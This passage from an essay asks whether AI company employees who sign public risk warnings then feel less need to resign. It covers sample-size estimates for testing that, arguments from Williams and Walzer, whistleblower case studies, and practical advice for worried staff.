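n per group = 2.80² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. With 0.10 and 0.07, this is 7.84 × 0.1551 / 0.0009, or about 1,350 people per group. The researchers would need 2,700 worried employees, more than twice as many as signed the July 2026 statement. Less favorable assumptions make the number larger still.

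| What the researchers must detect | Assumption | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| A fall from 10% to 7% | Everyone invited publishes a statement | 1,350 |
| A fall from 2% to 1% | Researchers count only resignations | 2,300 |
| A fall from 10% to 8.5% | Only half of those invited publish one | 5,850 |

Researchers would need more groups of the same size to learn which mechanism was responsible. One group might write statements that nobody reads, which should remove any effect on reputation but leave some relief from guilt.

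Even with enough participants, a study could miss part of the effect because employees talk to one another. People in the neutral group would see their colleagues' statements and might conclude that enough was already being done, which would reduce action in both groups. Some employees might also avoid answering honestly. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) discusses self-censorship at AI companies, where staff may worry about breaching confidentiality agreements and may all gain when the company releases a model or rises in value.

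The study would also be hard to justify, because the researchers would be asking more than a thousand people to keep quiet about a danger they think the public should hear about. If substitution is real, the study would also lead some of the other participants not to make a sacrifice they would otherwise have made.

### Evidence that is easier to collect

Psychologists could run a similar test on people with less at stake by hiring online workers for a task in which every correct answer takes money from a charity. A randomly chosen half would write a message saying that they regret this, and then everyone would choose between continuing and doing a harmless task for lower pay. Recruiting 2,700 participants would be manageable, and the experiment would include all three steps of the charge. Participants who switched would give up only a few dollars, so a result in either direction would be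 only modest evidence about resignations.

People who organize open letters could also collect evidence on whether signing replaces other action. They could invite a random half of a company's employees to sign a month before the rest, then compare what the two halves did during that month. Few people resign so quickly, but some might ask to change teams or object to a project.

Repeated surveys could follow people for longer. In *evhub's Shortform*, an online discussion thread, one outsider suggested that an AI company poll all its employees every quarter on when AI would match human abilities, and publish the results. Another outsider proposed asking Anthropic's staff how they would act if the alternative were being fired, and asking them again on the assumption that such AI was one to three years away.

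Researchers could use answers like these, collected before and after a letter, to compare signers and non-signers who had been equally likely to leave beforehand. If the signers then became less willing to leave than the non-signers, substitution would be more plausible. But the two groups would still differ in ways the survey missed, and the answers would be useful only if employees trusted that their responses were anonymous.

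We could learn more about individuals from private documents. Suppose several signers of a public warning had written resignation letters in the weeks before it and abandoned them soon afterwards. That would be the first evidence that people like Ines exist, though it wouldn't prove that signing changed their minds, since a manager might have offered them better projects.

### Whether concern means anything without a price

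Even if researchers found no substitution, a critic might still object to people who voice alarm and give nothing up. In *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), the philosopher Bernard Williams asked when we can fairly accuse someone of caring more about his own virtue than about other people. A self-indulgent man thinks about his own generosity and enjoys having expressed it, whereas a generous man thinks about what somebody needs. The Williams complaint would apply to AI staff who want to be people who worry about the danger more than they want the danger to shrink.

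Williams was writing about people who refuse to do something distasteful even though refusing leads to a worse result. The complaint can therefore apply to an engineer who quits as well as to one who signs and stays. If she leaves mainly to keep her hands clean, and a reckless successor takes over, she may have protected her self-image but left the public worse off.

But Williams thought people could say "not through me" out of fear, pride or ordinary concern for others, rather than self-indulgence. He thought someone who sacrifices a lot is less likely to be self-indulgent, but still could be. He also warned that people can't easily tell which motive is at work, in others or in themselves.

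Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, imagined a leader who believes that torture is always wrong but orders it to find bombs hidden in apartment buildings. Walzer thought that the leader could be right to give the order and still be guilty of a wrong. He argued that the leader's willingness to acknowledge and bear that guilt is the only evidence he can offer that he is a good man.

Anyone can claim to suffer, though. Walzer distrusted the politician who sends others to their deaths with a heavy heart, since "he himself fixes the price he pays". He was more attracted to the view he found in a play by Albert Camus, in which assassins accept execution for the killings they believe they had to commit. Walzer wanted us to imagine a penalty that fits the politician's wrong, though he admitted that nobody is in a position to impose one. Tillyris's *Dirty Hands and Suffering* describes how some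 philosophers regard suffering as the right response from a responsible politician. But an engineer's suffering doesn't help the people she may have endangered.

One of Walzer's examples resembles the idea that a gesture relieves guilt. Some firing squads load a few rifles with blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he killed the prisoner. Walzer had no objection to this if the execution was just. But he concluded that if a soldier believes the prisoner is innocent, fires anyway and takes comfort from the blanks, his belief is not morally serious.

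That standard seems too harsh, because it implies that an engineer who feels better after signing a letter never seriously believed her work was wrong. The Catholics who gave less after confession than others gave before it presumably believed they had sinned. If relief can weaken a sincere person's urge to make amends, we can't infer from Ines's relief that she was as insincere as Martin.

Walzer and Williams were also judging the person, but a warning can be useful whatever it reveals about the person who gives it. In 2024, current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter arguing for "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited the letter when discussing how information about risks can reach people who could act on it, including by protecting whistleblowers. We don't know whether the report would have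 covered whistleblower protections without the letter, but the letter had at least reached people who advise on policy.

A warning can be more effective when the person giving it gives something up. In *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described a surge of public attention after Coxon announced that he had quit. Many of his colleagues had already warned of similar dangers while keeping their jobs.

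Speaking up can also be an early step towards doing more. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, examined whistleblowers from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. Half made their first report to someone outside their organization, and more than 80% had done so by their last report. Between 57% and 67% suffered retaliation. At least a fifth exposed wrongdoing in which they had been complicit.

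Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers. Such lists leave out people who complained once to a manager, felt better and let the matter drop, and they are the people accused of letting displays of concern replace action. The cases show that expressing concern can come before costly action, but not how often it replaces it.

Saunders followed a similar path at OpenAI. He and several colleagues argued for a commitment not to release high-risk systems unless the company could reduce the risk. OpenAI made the commitment, but he still had doubts about the company's leadership and about who would decide whether a system was safe enough, and he eventually resigned. Voicing objections didn't stop him from acting, although he may have been unusually determined from the start.

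### Advice for staff and their critics

An employee worried about her work can state in advance which event would make her change what she does. Saunders's advice on having a way out included writing such conditions down. He was thinking partly of the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. Joseph Rotblat resigned from it once it was clear that Germany would not get the bomb. Another physicist, Robert Wilson, had also joined because of the Nazis. He thought half-heartedly about leaving when Germany surrendered, but stayed until the bombings of Japan and later regretted staying. We can't know whether a written condition would have made Wilson leave, but it would have reminded him that his original reason for joining was gone.

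A condition for resigning has to be specific. One Anthropic employee had written down several events that would make them resign, including a severe or willful violation of the company's safety policy. When Anthropic rewrote the policy, critics asked whether this met the condition. The employee replied that changing a policy is different from violating it, and gave clearer examples of a violation, such as retaliating against someone who reports a breach. Listing such examples before the policy changed would have left less to argue about.

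A private promise to leave later could also make it easier to stay now, much as the prospect of donating seems to have encouraged cheating in Cojoc and Stoian's dice experiment. An employee can reduce this risk by tying the promise to an early, observable event and asking someone outside the company to hold her to it.

It also helps if an employee can afford to leave. A comment on the essay *Selling out to AI companies is bad* raised the idea of living well below an AI salary, saving most of the rest and keeping enough friends outside the company. Whether or not moral licensing exists, these habits would weaken other reasons for staying, such as pay and the fear of losing colleagues.

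The support for these and other measures varies.

| Advice | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| State in advance which event would make you act | Saunders's argument and the examples of Rotblat and Wilson | Weak; nobody has tested it on AI staff, and a distant condition could become an excuse |
| Save money and keep friends outside the company | Reasoning about incentives | Plausible but untested |
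| State in a public warning how little it will achieve without new laws | People who learned how little a nudge would do were more willing to support a carbon tax | Limited; one experiment with hypothetical choices |
| Don't discourage people from signing | People randomly invited to sign a petition gave more on average | Moderate for small gifts; none for resignations |
| Ask signers for a specific next step | The foot-in-the-door experiments | Moderate for small favors; no large replications known |
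| Protect staff who report problems | Fear of retaliation discouraged whistleblowers in over 40% of Beri and Baker's cases | Moderate, but from 30 famous cases |

Critics who want AI staff to do more could combine several of these measures. They could write to the signers afterwards, instead of telling people not to sign, and ask what each will do if the government hasn't acted within a year. Ruth could honestly answer that she will carry on as before. Martin would have to make a promise that others could check. Ines would have a date for returning to her unfinished resignation letter.
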